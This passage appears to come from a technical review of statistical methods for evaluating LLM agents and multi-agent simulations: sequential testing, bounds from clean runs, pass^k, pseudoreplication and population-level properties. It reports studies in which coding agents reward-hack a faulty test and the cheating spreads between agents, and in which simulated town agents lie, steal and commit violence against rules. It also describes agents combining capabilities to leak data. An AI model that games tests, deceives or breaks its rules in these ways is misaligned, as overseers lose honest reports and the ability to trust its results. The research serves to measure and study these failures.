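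2. A running total starts at 0. Each passing run adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118, and each failing run adds ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693. These numbers measure how much better the unacceptable probability explains the result than the acceptable one does.
3. The test ends with a "pass" if the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) = −2.251, and with a "fail" if it rises to ln((1 − β)/α) = +2.890. Otherwise, the tester makes another run.

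One failing run cancels about six passing ones. A system passes after 20 runs if none fail, after 26 if one fails, and after 33 if two fail. The test ends with a "fail" if five of the first nine runs fail.

To find the expected number of runs, we can divide the average final total by the average change per run. If the true probability is 0.90, the test ends at the lower boundary 95% of the time and at the upper one 5% of the time, so the average final total is 0.95 × (−2.251) + 0.05 × 2.890 = −1.994. The average change per run is 0.90 × (−0.118) + 0.10 × 0.693 = −0.0367. The expected number of runs is therefore about 54. If the true probability is 0.80, the corresponding figures are 2.376 and 0.0444, and the answer is again about 54. (The true averages are slightly higher, because the total usually overshoots a boundary a little.)

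For the same example, Bhardwaj reports 52 and 34 runs, which do not follow from the paper's formulas. Bhardwaj also states that a test with a fixed number of runs would need 109, but the paper's formula gives 190. That formula includes a factor of two meant for comparing two versions. The standard calculation for one version and a fixed threshold gives about 102, so the sequential test saves a little under half of the runs, rather than the 52% and 69% that Bhardwaj reports.

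The saving is smaller for systems between the two chosen probabilities. If the true probability is about 85.5%, the effects of passing and failing runs on the total cancel out on average, and the test takes about 80 runs. Either verdict is quite likely, since the error limits apply only to systems at or beyond the two chosen values. A tester can set a maximum number of runs and call the result inconclusive if the total has reached neither boundary by then.

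Recalculating the Wilson interval after every run and stopping as soon as it gives a clear verdict raises the error rate above the stated 5%, because each check is another opportunity to reach a wrong verdict by chance. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) warns that ordinary fixed-size tests are invalid when the results influence when testing stops, and notes that testers often stop early because of budgets or because a provider withdraws a model.

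*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses a more flexible method based on e-values, which are like winnings in a fair bet. Suppose a gambler starts with one credit, doubles the stake after each failing run and keeps eight-ninths of it after each passing run. If 90% of runs pass, the stake changes on average by a factor of 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the bet is fair. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 credits is then at most 1 in 20. If it does, the tester has good evidence that the satisfaction probability is below 90%, no matter when or why the test stopped.

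*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that combines the results with a prior estimate and stops testing when the combined estimate is precise enough. The method requires the model to behave consistently throughout the test. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the result describes a mixture of two systems. The other methods have the same problem.

### What AgentAssay's experiments measured

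Bhardwaj tried AgentAssay on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in online shopping, customer support and code generation. The experiments took 7,605 trials and cost $227. In the main comparison, a fixed-size test used 100 trials per check and the sequential test used 22.

Every agent in that comparison had a pass rate of 100%, which is the best case for sequential testing. The running total falls by the same amount after every trial, so every test stopped after the same number of trials, giving a standard deviation of zero. Agents with pass rates closer to the threshold would have needed more trials.

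Bhardwaj introduced no faults, so the experiments cannot show how often AgentAssay catches one. The paper gives ordinary pass/fail testing a detection rate of zero, but there was no drop in the pass rate to detect. A second method compares "fingerprints" of traces, which include the tools an agent used, the number of steps and any errors. Its reported detection rate is 86% in the results table but 79% or 80% in parts of the text. Without a known change to look for, nobody can tell how many of these detections were false alarms.

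The trials were also very short, with four of the five models averaging 106 to 142 tokens per trial. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the experiments did not cover agents that take hundreds of steps, and leaves multi-agent systems to future work. The three verdicts can still be used for the market because they need only a pass or a fail from each run, but the reported savings may not carry over.

### When no violation has appeared

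A threshold of 85% makes little sense for a "never" property. One double payment disproves the claim that the refund agent never pays twice, however many other runs were clean. A record without violations is harder to interpret. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that if every run succeeds, the usual estimate of the standard error is zero, even though the true success probability may still be below one.

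If the true violation rate is *v*, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *v*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *v* that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 20 runs, the bound is close to 3/*n*. Showing that violations occur in fewer than one run in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs.

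Common practice falls far short of this. *DUCTILE* (2026), which concerns agents for engineering analysis, calculates that it takes 29 consecutive clean runs to show a success rate of at least 90%, and 299 to show 99%. But because runs are expensive, it recommends three during development and at least ten before deployment, with more for critical or highly autonomous agents. Ten clean runs are compatible with a violation in one run out of four. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* requires safety-critical tasks to succeed in every run, but an agent that fails in 5% of runs would pass a ten-run version of that test 60% of the time.

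A reported violation rate of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers and found that they counted different things. One counted repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks, each with 30 attempts. Without a denominator and a rounding rule, "0%" may not mean that there were no violations, since one violation in 250 runs is 0.4%, which rounds to 0%.

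What a clean record implies for later use also depends on whether the agent keeps its partial progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous multi-stage task. Evaluators start the agent at the beginning of each stage and record whether it completes that stage. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages, and the evaluators want to be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task.

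Each try at a single stage counts as one attempt. These 40 results support the claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the stages it has completed. The results are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at every stage. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is only about 0.006%, while four successes with failures in between are much more likely.

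The same difference could matter in the market. A buyer that remembers earlier runs may gradually learn how to obtain a second refund, and clean runs with a buyer whose memory is reset each time would be little evidence against that. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the agent is never more likely to complete a stage in use than it was in the test, which the test cannot check.

### Succeeding every time

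A company that uses the market every day needs a long series of good runs. The measure pass^k is the probability that *k* runs all succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass^k is *p* to the power *k*. At 90% per run, the chance that ten runs all succeed is about 35%. Even at 99%, the chance that 300 runs all succeed is only about 5%.

To estimate pass^k from *n* recorded runs of which *c* succeeded, testers calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

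pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience.

That reading is too definite for ten runs. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance that eight runs all succeed is 16.8%. The estimate from ten runs would have been 0% with seven successes, 20% with nine and 100% with ten. Over many such tests, the estimates average out to 16.8%, but any one of them can be far off. Testers therefore need many more than *k* runs to estimate pass^k well.

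Pass^k also shows whether failures are spread evenly across issues. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one set-up of the coding agent DeepSWE-preview ten times on each of 500 software issues. It solved an average of 34.4% of issues per run and, with five attempts per issue, solved 52.9% at least once. Its pass^5 was 15.5%. If every issue had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass^5 would be only about 0.5%, so the agent must have solved some issues almost every time and others rarely or never.

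*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that any hidden condition shared by the runs has this effect. Suppose a model provider's server is in good condition on half of all days and in poor condition on the rest. Every run succeeds on a good day, and 60% succeed on a poor one. The average success rate is 80%, but eight runs on the same day all succeed about 51% of the time, compared with 16.8% if the runs were independent. A tester who made all eight runs on a good day would overestimate the success rate. The paper recommends treating a large gap between these two percentages as a warning that the runs are not independent.

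Princeton University researchers found that all the models they examined were substantially more likely to succeed at least once in *k* attempts than to succeed in all *k*. Over 24 months of model development, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

### The run as the unit of evidence

A run of the market has 500 steps and perhaps 20 orders, but those orders are not independent tests, because one problem can make several of them late. Suppose ten runs contain 200 orders, of which 190 close on time. Treating the orders as independent gives a Wilson interval of 91% to 97% for the on-time rate. But if all ten late orders came from one run, in which the seller became confused early on, then nine runs out of ten went well, and the interval for that rate is 60% to 98%.

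*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) makes the same point about a network simulation that records a million packets in one run. The run is one experimental unit, observed a million times. Counting each observation as a separate unit is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication. To avoid it, the paper recommends summarising each run by one number, such as its average delay, and doing the statistics on those numbers.

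Agents in the same run aren't independent either, even if they start as identical copies. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had groups of eight copies of a model discuss a budget for 30 rounds. Their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire then shifted more than those of copies given the same instructions but no discussion. The answers of copies that wrote a similar amount alone also shifted, though somewhat less, so the influence of other agents explains at most part of the change.

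Zheng and colleagues estimated that counting the eight agents separately could overstate the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91, so that eight agents would count as only about four independent ones. The estimate varied between conditions, and in some the agents in the same run showed no sign of resembling one another. A tester can't know in advance whether they will, so it is safer to count each run once.

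They therefore compared whole runs with an exact permutation test. This test calculates the difference between two groups of runs, then recalculates it for every possible way of dividing the same runs into groups of those sizes. The *p*-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one. With eight runs in one group and five in the other, there are 1,287 divisions, and for one of the two budgets only the real division gave so large a difference (*p* = 0.0008). With three runs in each group, there are only 20 divisions. Swapping the groups gives an equally large difference in the other direction, so at least 2 in 20 divisions count and the *p*-value cannot be lower than 0.10, which is above the customary 5% level, however different the groups are.

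Separate runs can also add no new information. In *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns*, Huang, Ru and colleagues (2026) tested three small systems with injected faults. Each system had 12 families of scenarios, ten seed variants per family and six versions of the software, which made 2,160 runs across the three systems. All ten variants gave the same outcome in every case. The runs called no language model, and the variants changed only details such as identifiers, values and file contents.

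The study's 2,160 runs therefore give only 216 distinct results. For example, the full version of one system completed the task in 9 of 12 families. Treating this as 90 of 120 runs would give a Wilson interval of 67% to 82%, compared with 47% to 91% for 9 of 12. Huang and colleagues report results by family and give no *p*-values. Even the wider interval would be hard to interpret, because they chose the families to represent particular faults rather than at random.

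Shared seeds cause a milder version of this problem. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) made 468 runs of agents discussing a topic, but analysed them in 36 groups, one for each combination of model, topic and seed. Groups with the same seed still had the same initial opinions and the same networks connecting the agents, so the paper warns that its confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

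For a live market, the tester should draw a new seed for each run, clear the agents' memories and spread the runs over several days. Bhardwaj also warns about caching, in which a provider stores a response and reuses it for identical requests. Fifty runs could then contain far fewer than fifty independent decisions.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking automates much of this procedure. The software runs a simulation repeatedly, measures a quantity in each run and stops when the estimate is as precise as the tester requested. It doesn't need a description of how the simulated system works. Probabilistic model checking instead calculates the answer from an explicit model of every state and the probability of each transition. Bhardwaj considers such a model infeasible for language-model agents. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found no study that used the method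 to check such agents' plans.

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, applied statistical model checking to the Schelling model, a classic simulation of segregation. Agents of two groups live on a grid. An agent is "happy" if enough of its neighbours belong to its own group, and moves if not. In the new version, one agent used a language model to decide which neighbours were similar, based on statements such as "Sky is beautiful". The roughly 320 other agents compared group labels as usual.

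The model checker, MultiVeStA, needs a simulation to do only three things: reset with a new seed, advance one step, and return a measurement. Blando and colleagues asked for the average share of happy agents at each of 60 steps, with a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1. Both versions needed 20 simulations. The share rose from about 0.65 to about 1 in both, and statistical tests found no significant difference between them. The original version took about 2 seconds in total, while the version with the language model took 8,917 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours. The language model answered 61 requests per simulation, at about 7.3 seconds each.

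The experiment shows that the method can work with a language model inside the simulation, but it was an easy case. One unusual agent among hundreds has little effect on the average, and its task was so simple that the chosen model had made no mistakes in preliminary checks. (Two smaller models did make mistakes or got stuck, and Blando and colleagues left them out.)

Twenty simulations were enough because the average share of happy agents varied little from run to run. A yes-or-no property varies much more, so for a confidence interval of the same width, a property that holds in about 90% of runs would need roughly 140 simulations, and one that holds in half of them would need about 380. Running 380 simulations at the speed of the language-model version would take about two days.

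### Testing many properties at once

One set of runs can test many properties, since checking another property on a recorded trace requires no new calls to the agents' models. But each additional test is another chance of a false result. If a tester checks 20 independent properties that are all satisfactory, and each has a 5% chance of a false "fail", the chance of at least one false "fail" is 64%.

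AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The tester calculates a *p*-value for each property, sorts them from smallest to largest, and compares the smallest with α/*m*, where *m* is the number of properties, the next with α/(*m* − 1), and so on, until one exceeds its limit. Suppose the market's five ledger rules have *p*-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30. With α at 5%, the first three limits are 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so the first two rules fail and the procedure stops at the third. Without the correction, four rules would have failed. The method remains valid when properties tend to fail together, as they often do in the same run.

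False passes are less of a problem under AgentAssay's rule that a set passes only when every property does. A set with one bad property can pass only if that property passes by mistake, so adding properties does not raise the risk of a false pass. However, adding properties does make a good set less likely to pass. If each of five good properties independently has a 90% chance of a "pass" verdict, all five pass only 59% of the time.

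The tester can avoid the correction for "never" properties by combining them into a single property, that no run breaks any of the five rules. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which runs break at least one rule is 1%. Separate bounds that hold jointly with 95% confidence would be about 1.5% for each rule. The tester should choose the rules before looking at the traces, because a rule suggested by an odd event in the recorded runs must be tested on fresh runs.

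### What the runs cost

Bhardwaj estimates that testing 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if a complex agent run costs $5 to $15. In the market, a run can involve up to 500 model calls, so 300 runs could require 150,000 calls.

Researchers who simulate societies of agents face the same constraint. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) made 30 independent runs of a simulated online forum, each covering 30 days, because a single run cannot show how much results vary. In one group of experiments, *SocioVerse2* (2026) used ten runs for agents that follow simple rules but only three for each language model. It ran its multi-year forecasts only once because repeating them would have exceeded a typical research budget.

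Testers can save money without weakening the evidence by stopping a run once it has broken an invariant, and stopping the whole test when Wald's total reaches a boundary. A cheaper model can also help find faults in the scenario itself. Bhardwaj also proposes replacing some of the expensive model's runs with runs from a cheaper one, if the two behave similarly. That is risky for rare violations, because two models may agree on ordinary runs and still differ on a violation that occurs in one run out of 300.

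Testers also have to decide how to divide the runs among scenarios. After 300 clean runs of one scenario, the upper bound on its violation rate is 1%. If the tester instead gets 50 clean runs of each of six scenarios, the bound for each one is about 6%, but the bound on their average violation rate is still 1%. A tester who cares about the average therefore gets the same bound by dividing the runs, and has a much better chance of finding a fault that appears only in one situation, such as while the refund agent is down. If a violation in one scenario could do far more harm than in the others, that scenario needs most of the runs.

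## Properties of whole populations over long runs

Most of the market's rules concern one agent or one exchange between agents. A tester can check all of these in every run and still miss changes in the market as a whole, so it helps to sort properties by how many agents they involve.

An agent property depends on what one agent does. For example, an evaluator can check that the refund agent never pays twice for one item by looking only at that agent's payments. An interaction property depends on how agents respond to one another. To check that every order closes within 20 steps, an evaluator needs both the buyer's offer and the seller's answer. A population property depends on the whole group. If the market grew to 100 agents, a tester might require that at least 90 of them can still afford an item at step 500, which no single agent's record could show.

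A group can do well while some of its members do badly. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, gave five small models a store of energy, which they spent on every token they generated and earned back by answering questions correctly. An agent that ran out became inactive until another agent donated some energy. When instructed to maximise the group's total energy, the agents donated to revive others and sometimes became inactive as a result. The same donation can help satisfy "most agents are active at the end" and violate "no agent ever runs out", so the tester has to decide beforehand which property matters.

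### Why safe agents may not form a safe group

Companies usually test an agent alone before letting it work with others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

Agents can combine their capabilities. Suppose one agent can read customers' bank details but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can send messages outside but cannot read the details. Neither can leak the details alone, but they can if they talk to each other. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever a forbidden capability requires two others at once. The smallest case has three capabilities: the two that the agents combine and the forbidden one that they unlock.

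Two agents that are each safe alone cannot become unsafe together if every capability is unlocked by a single other one. Anything the pair could reach would then start from a capability that one of them already had, so that agent could have reached it alone. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that combining safe agents produces a safe system. Only observation can show how often real agents combine their capabilities to reach something neither could reach alone.

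The other argument is that agents behave differently in groups, because other agents add things to an agent's record that were absent when it was tested alone. Reid and colleagues list six ways groups fail: errors pass from agent to agent, messages lose information, agents misjudge what others know, they agree with one another's mistakes, they pursue aims that hurt the group, and they fail together because they share a model.

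Shared failure is the easiest of these properties to put into numbers. Suppose three agents check every refund, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss about one bad refund in 1,000. If they are copies of one model and overlook the same cases, all three miss one in ten, even though each agent's own test score is the same as before.

Whether a group of safe agents can be unsafe depends on what "safe" means. If a safe agent keeps a rule whatever it sees, then a group of safe agents keeps any rule that merely applies to each member, such as "nobody pays twice". The group can fail only if "safe" means something weaker, such as "passed its tests alone", or if the rule is about the group and no member can keep it by itself. Both conditions are common in practice, because nobody can test an agent on everything that other agents might say to it, and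 testers care about group failures such as leaks, shortages and collapses.

To attribute misbehavior to the group, the tester needs to show that the same model, with the same instructions and tools, follows a rule when run alone and breaks it in a group. Observing misbehavior in the group is not enough, because its members might have misbehaved anyway. Nothing else may differ between the two tests, and it is easy to introduce other differences by accident.

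### How cheating spread among coding agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments of this kind. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade code written for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

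When agents built on gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.

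But 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had no teammate to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members not given it cheated in 4 of 68. A tester who compared only lone agents with new teams would have mistaken the prompt's effect for an effect of working in a group.

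The fairest measure of contagion therefore compares records that differ only in the number of accepted cheats they contain.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For gpt-5.6-luna, the rise from 44% to 96% is smaller than the rise from 7% to 94% seen in a comparison with lone agents, but still large. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Whether cheating spreads therefore depends on which models are in the group, so a result for one mixture may not hold for another.

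Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, so the property "the reviewer rejects every cheat" held in almost every exchange. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, about a third, cheated too, although the cheat was nearly always labeled "rejected". Vaid suggests that agents got a method from the record as well as permission, since it included code that passed a test honest code could not pass.

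Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that had been recorded as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. In the networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In the networks where the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% by that later round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time.

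These figures come from only one of the two problems the networks worked on; no agent cheated on the other. The paper's counts imply that eight networks had the first problem and four the second, so the 30% and the 12% each rest on about four networks, although the experiment's total is 9,167 agents, counting each agent once per round. The spread is real on the first problem, but two problems are weak evidence of how often it would happen on others.

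The smaller experiments give stronger evidence because Vaid changed one feature of the record in each condition and used dozens of separate agents. They support the claim that an agent that seldom cheats when alone may usually cheat after seeing a successful cheat. They don't show how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first one in most experiments and every task contained a test that an honest agent could not pass.

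### Five towns with the same rules

Agents can pass on a cheat in a few rounds, but other changes in a population take days. Emergence World, the simulated town in which researchers checked agents' lies against a ledger, ran for 15 days. Each of its five worlds had ten agents with roles such as scientist or conflict mediator. Agents lost energy over time and died if they ran out or if the others voted to remove them. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools to commit all three.

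Akkil and colleagues describe each world with eleven indicators: survival, crime, voting, places visited, tools used, public writing, relationships, wealth and trade, additions to the constitution, dishonest or manipulative speech, and new tools. Survival and crime already give very different pictures.

| Model behind the agents | Alive at the end, out of ten | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
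| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixture of all four models | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 |

The crime totals come from Akkil and colleagues' post announcing the study. For the mixed world, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to only 237 punches, thefts and fires, perhaps because the post also counts intimidation.

The GPT-5-mini world would have passed a test requiring "fewer than ten crimes", even though every agent died because none did enough to stay alive. That pass would be nearly vacuous, since the limit held largely because the agents did so little. A limit on harm needs to be paired with a property that requires the population to survive and do something.

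Crime totals also make societies that die early look better. The Grok world had about a quarter as many crimes as the Gemini world, but it lasted only about four days. Both averaged roughly 46 crimes a day. In the mixed world, crime rose steeply and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the behaviour had run its course or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. The post mentions a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents had died.

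Deaths can also distort other measures. Akkil and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything, but they calculate it only for survivors. If five agents have 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10 credits, their Gini coefficient is 0.4. If the two poorest die, it falls to 0 and the town appears perfectly equal. A tester should decide in advance whether to count dead agents.

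No single indicator was enough to rank the worlds on the others. The Claude world had no crimes but 18 of the 39 confirmed lies. Its agents also approved 98% of the votes they cast, well above the 55% to 85% range that Akkil and colleagues call healthy. Whether that is a fault depends on the quality of the proposals, which the approval rate does not measure.

The mixed world bears most directly on the argument about safe agents. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own world but three in 8,168 actions in the mixed one, all by one of the two Claude agents there. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent partly follows its neighbours' conduct. The effect also went the other way, with crimes falling from 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own world to 0.4% in the mixed one. Three crimes by one agent are weak evidence, and Akkil and colleagues say they are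 illustrating what the platform can reveal, not making causal claims about the models.

It is also unclear how many runs these results are based on. Akkil and colleagues say that they ran each configuration "several times", that the numbers varied but the general outcome stayed the same, and that they show one representative run of each. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, who later rebuilt the town, write in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) that the original team ran one world per model, five in all. The published logs cannot show which account is right because they cover only the representative runs. Without the number of repeats and their results, readers cannot tell how consistent the outcomes were across runs.

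### What counts as a stable society

Hyland-Wood and colleagues used their version, CoordX World, to test a shared-record product that can refuse forbidden actions. They have an interest in the result because two of them designed the underlying protocol and all three designed the rule system that runs on it. To limit bias, they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run. Their test design is useful regardless of the product's merits.

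The town again had ten agents, all built on a Grok model because Grok's world had been the most violent. A run counted as stable only if it met three conditions:

- at least five of the ten agents were alive at the end;
- the agents had accepted at least one vote on the final day;
- the number of crimes of each kind was within a limit set beforehand, which was zero wherever the rules allowed no crime.

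Each condition detects failures that the others miss. In one setting, the software blocked every criminal action, so no crimes occurred in any of the three runs. A test that only counted crimes would have passed all three, even though one run collapsed because all but three agents ran out of energy and died.

But a single combined verdict can hide which condition failed. In that first study, every unstable run that had crime limits failed because too many agents had died or because nobody had passed a vote on the last day. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded that their stability test had measured the economy more than crime. A tester should therefore also report the three results separately.

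The second study shows how much a society can vary under identical rules. In one condition, agents could report a crime and the shared record would prove it. Five runs with different seeds had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes. The average is 52, but the usual 95% interval for it extends from below zero to about 116.

In a comparison condition, a report's chance of success was only the rate that police in New South Wales achieve for the same offence. The five runs had 21, 68, 46, 67 and 65 crimes, an average of 53. A tester who compared the two conditions on the first seed alone would have concluded that certain proof multiplies crime by almost six, and on the last seed alone that it cuts crime by 97%.

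The testers registered a prediction that certain proof would reduce crimes in at least three of the five pairs of runs, and it did in exactly three. If proof made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, the prediction would still come true half the time. Registering a prediction keeps testers from changing it later, but it does not make an easy prediction informative. Pairing the runs by seed also helped little, because the model could still give different answers with the same seed.

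Nearly all of this variation came from one agent, Anchor, which was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict". It committed 251 of the 260 crimes in the condition with certain proof. The town's crime total was therefore little more than a record of one agent's behaviour, even though it looks like a population property. Recalculating any total without its largest contributor is a simple check for this problem.

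Anchor also casts doubt on one result from Emergence World, which used the same ten profiles. In the mixed world, Gemini played Anchor, and Grok played three other agents. Grok's crime rate may have fallen there because Grok no longer had the profile most inclined to crime, rather than because its neighbours influenced it. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to run the mixture several times, assigning the models to different profiles each time.

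### What a longer run can reveal

If the chance of a violation is the same at every step, ten runs of 500 steps reveal as much as one run of 5,000, and are better evidence because they are independent. A longer run is worthwhile only if its later steps differ from its earlier ones, as they do when supplies run down, memories fill up, habits spread or members die. For example, a thousand one-day runs of the GPT-5-mini world might have shown nothing worse than some idle agents.

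*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) measures the difference between early and late behaviour in simpler societies. Bin Tareaf built a test suite called SILICA, in which groups of agents take part in five classic social experiments, and compared 9,115 runs with twelve open-weight models to published results for people.

In an experiment called the public-goods game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player, so the giver loses 0.6 points but the group receives 1.6. If all four give everything, each ends the round with 32 points instead of 20. People typically give about half their points at first and much less by round ten.

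In the first round, eight of the eleven models with enough data gave about as much as people do, but by the tenth round none did. Seven were giving more than at the start, three had not changed, and one was giving less. A tester who repeated only the first round many times would have become increasingly confident that most of these models behave like people.

The useful length of a run depends on the slowest process that matters. Suppose a tester has 60 days of simulated time, and in 30% of runs the population collapses on day five. Sixty one-day runs would never show a collapse. Four 15-day runs would have a 76% chance of showing at least one (1 − 0.7⁴). Eight seven-day runs would raise that chance to 94% and use slightly less simulated time. Once runs are long enough to include the process, adding more of them usually helps more than making them longer.

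The tester rarely knows in advance that day five is the dangerous one. The system's timescales give some guidance, such as how long a full store of energy lasts or how far back an agent's memory reaches. In CoordX World, energy fell from full to zero in six hours. The designers had made such rules five times faster than in the original so that a three-day run could replace a fifteen-day one. Either run lasts about as long as twelve full stores of energy.

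The simulation sped up hunger, but each agent still took one turn per hour, so it had at most 72 turns in three days to form alliances, build a reputation or organise a vote. Speeding up only some processes changes the balance between fast and slow ones, which may affect any property that depends on that balance. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that a vote to remove a criminal, for instance, had little time to develop.

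Short runs also end before some consequences can appear. In the third CoordX study, eight punishments were not followed by another crime from the same agent. Seven of them came in the last two hours of a run, so it is unclear whether those punishments worked or the run ended before the agent could reoffend.

Akkil and colleagues raise the possibility that long runs might become unnecessary. They found that their five worlds had diverged within the first week and that the general outcomes were "essentially fixed by then". If early signs can predict late collapse, testers could stop sooner and operators could step in. But they noticed the pattern after they knew how the worlds had ended, and they published only one run of each. In their mixed world, early crime figures pointed to a continued rise, but crime levelled off with three survivors. A fair test would fix a forecasting rule after the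 first few worlds and apply it to new ones.

Another way to save time is to store the complete state of several long runs at, say, day ten and start many short runs from each. This gives far more evidence about late behaviour for the same computing time. But runs that start from the same state share its history, so five runs from each of ten states are better evidence than fifty runs from one.

### Whether simulated societies resemble deployed ones

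Simulated societies can respond to details that should not matter. In SILICA's repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose in each round whether to cooperate. The model Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85% of rounds, but its cooperation fell by 58 percentage points when Bin Tareaf listed the same two options in the opposite order.

Such extreme cases were a minority. Changes that only presented the same information differently had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the substance of what agents were told, or to settings such as group size, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. Still, a tester cannot assume that a model is unaffected by presentation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the layout of an agent's description, but not its content, shifted cooperation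 by 76 percentage points in one frontier model and by one point in another.

The setting can also produce the right result for the wrong reason. In another SILICA experiment, 24 agents met in pairs and tried to settle on a common name from a list of ten. With six models, the agents agreed within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the software could detect agreement, apparently without any negotiation. But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each agent received its own shuffled list, the agents still agreed with five of those models, but needed 75 to 129 interactions. With the sixth, Qwen2.5-7B, they took far longer and agreed in only two runs out of three. This suggests that the shared order explained the fast agreement, although the property "the group settles on one name" mostly held without it.

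Bin Tareaf grades findings on three levels. An exploratory finding holds in at least one model under the original set-up. A robust finding also holds when the set-up changes, in at least three model families. A transferable finding must also match human results, and the agents must appear to reach those results in a similar way to humans. Only the formation of a common name was graded robust, and no finding was graded transferable. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

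Resemblance to people is the right standard when social scientists use agents as substitutes for human subjects. It matters less for predicting how a company's agents will behave, because those agents don't need to act like people. The sensitivity results still matter, since a deployed system will differ from its test in many such details. Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need stronger checks of this kind, with the strictest for simulations that guide policy.

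Some of what happens in a simulated town also reflects how its designers tuned it. In the first trial runs of CoordX World, every agent died for lack of energy, so the team added paid work. Later, the team chose from three rewards for crime, taking the smallest that produced at least ten crimes a day. The resulting crime rate therefore doesn't measure how criminal Grok agents are elsewhere. A comparison between two conditions in the same town is more informative, because the tuning affects both.

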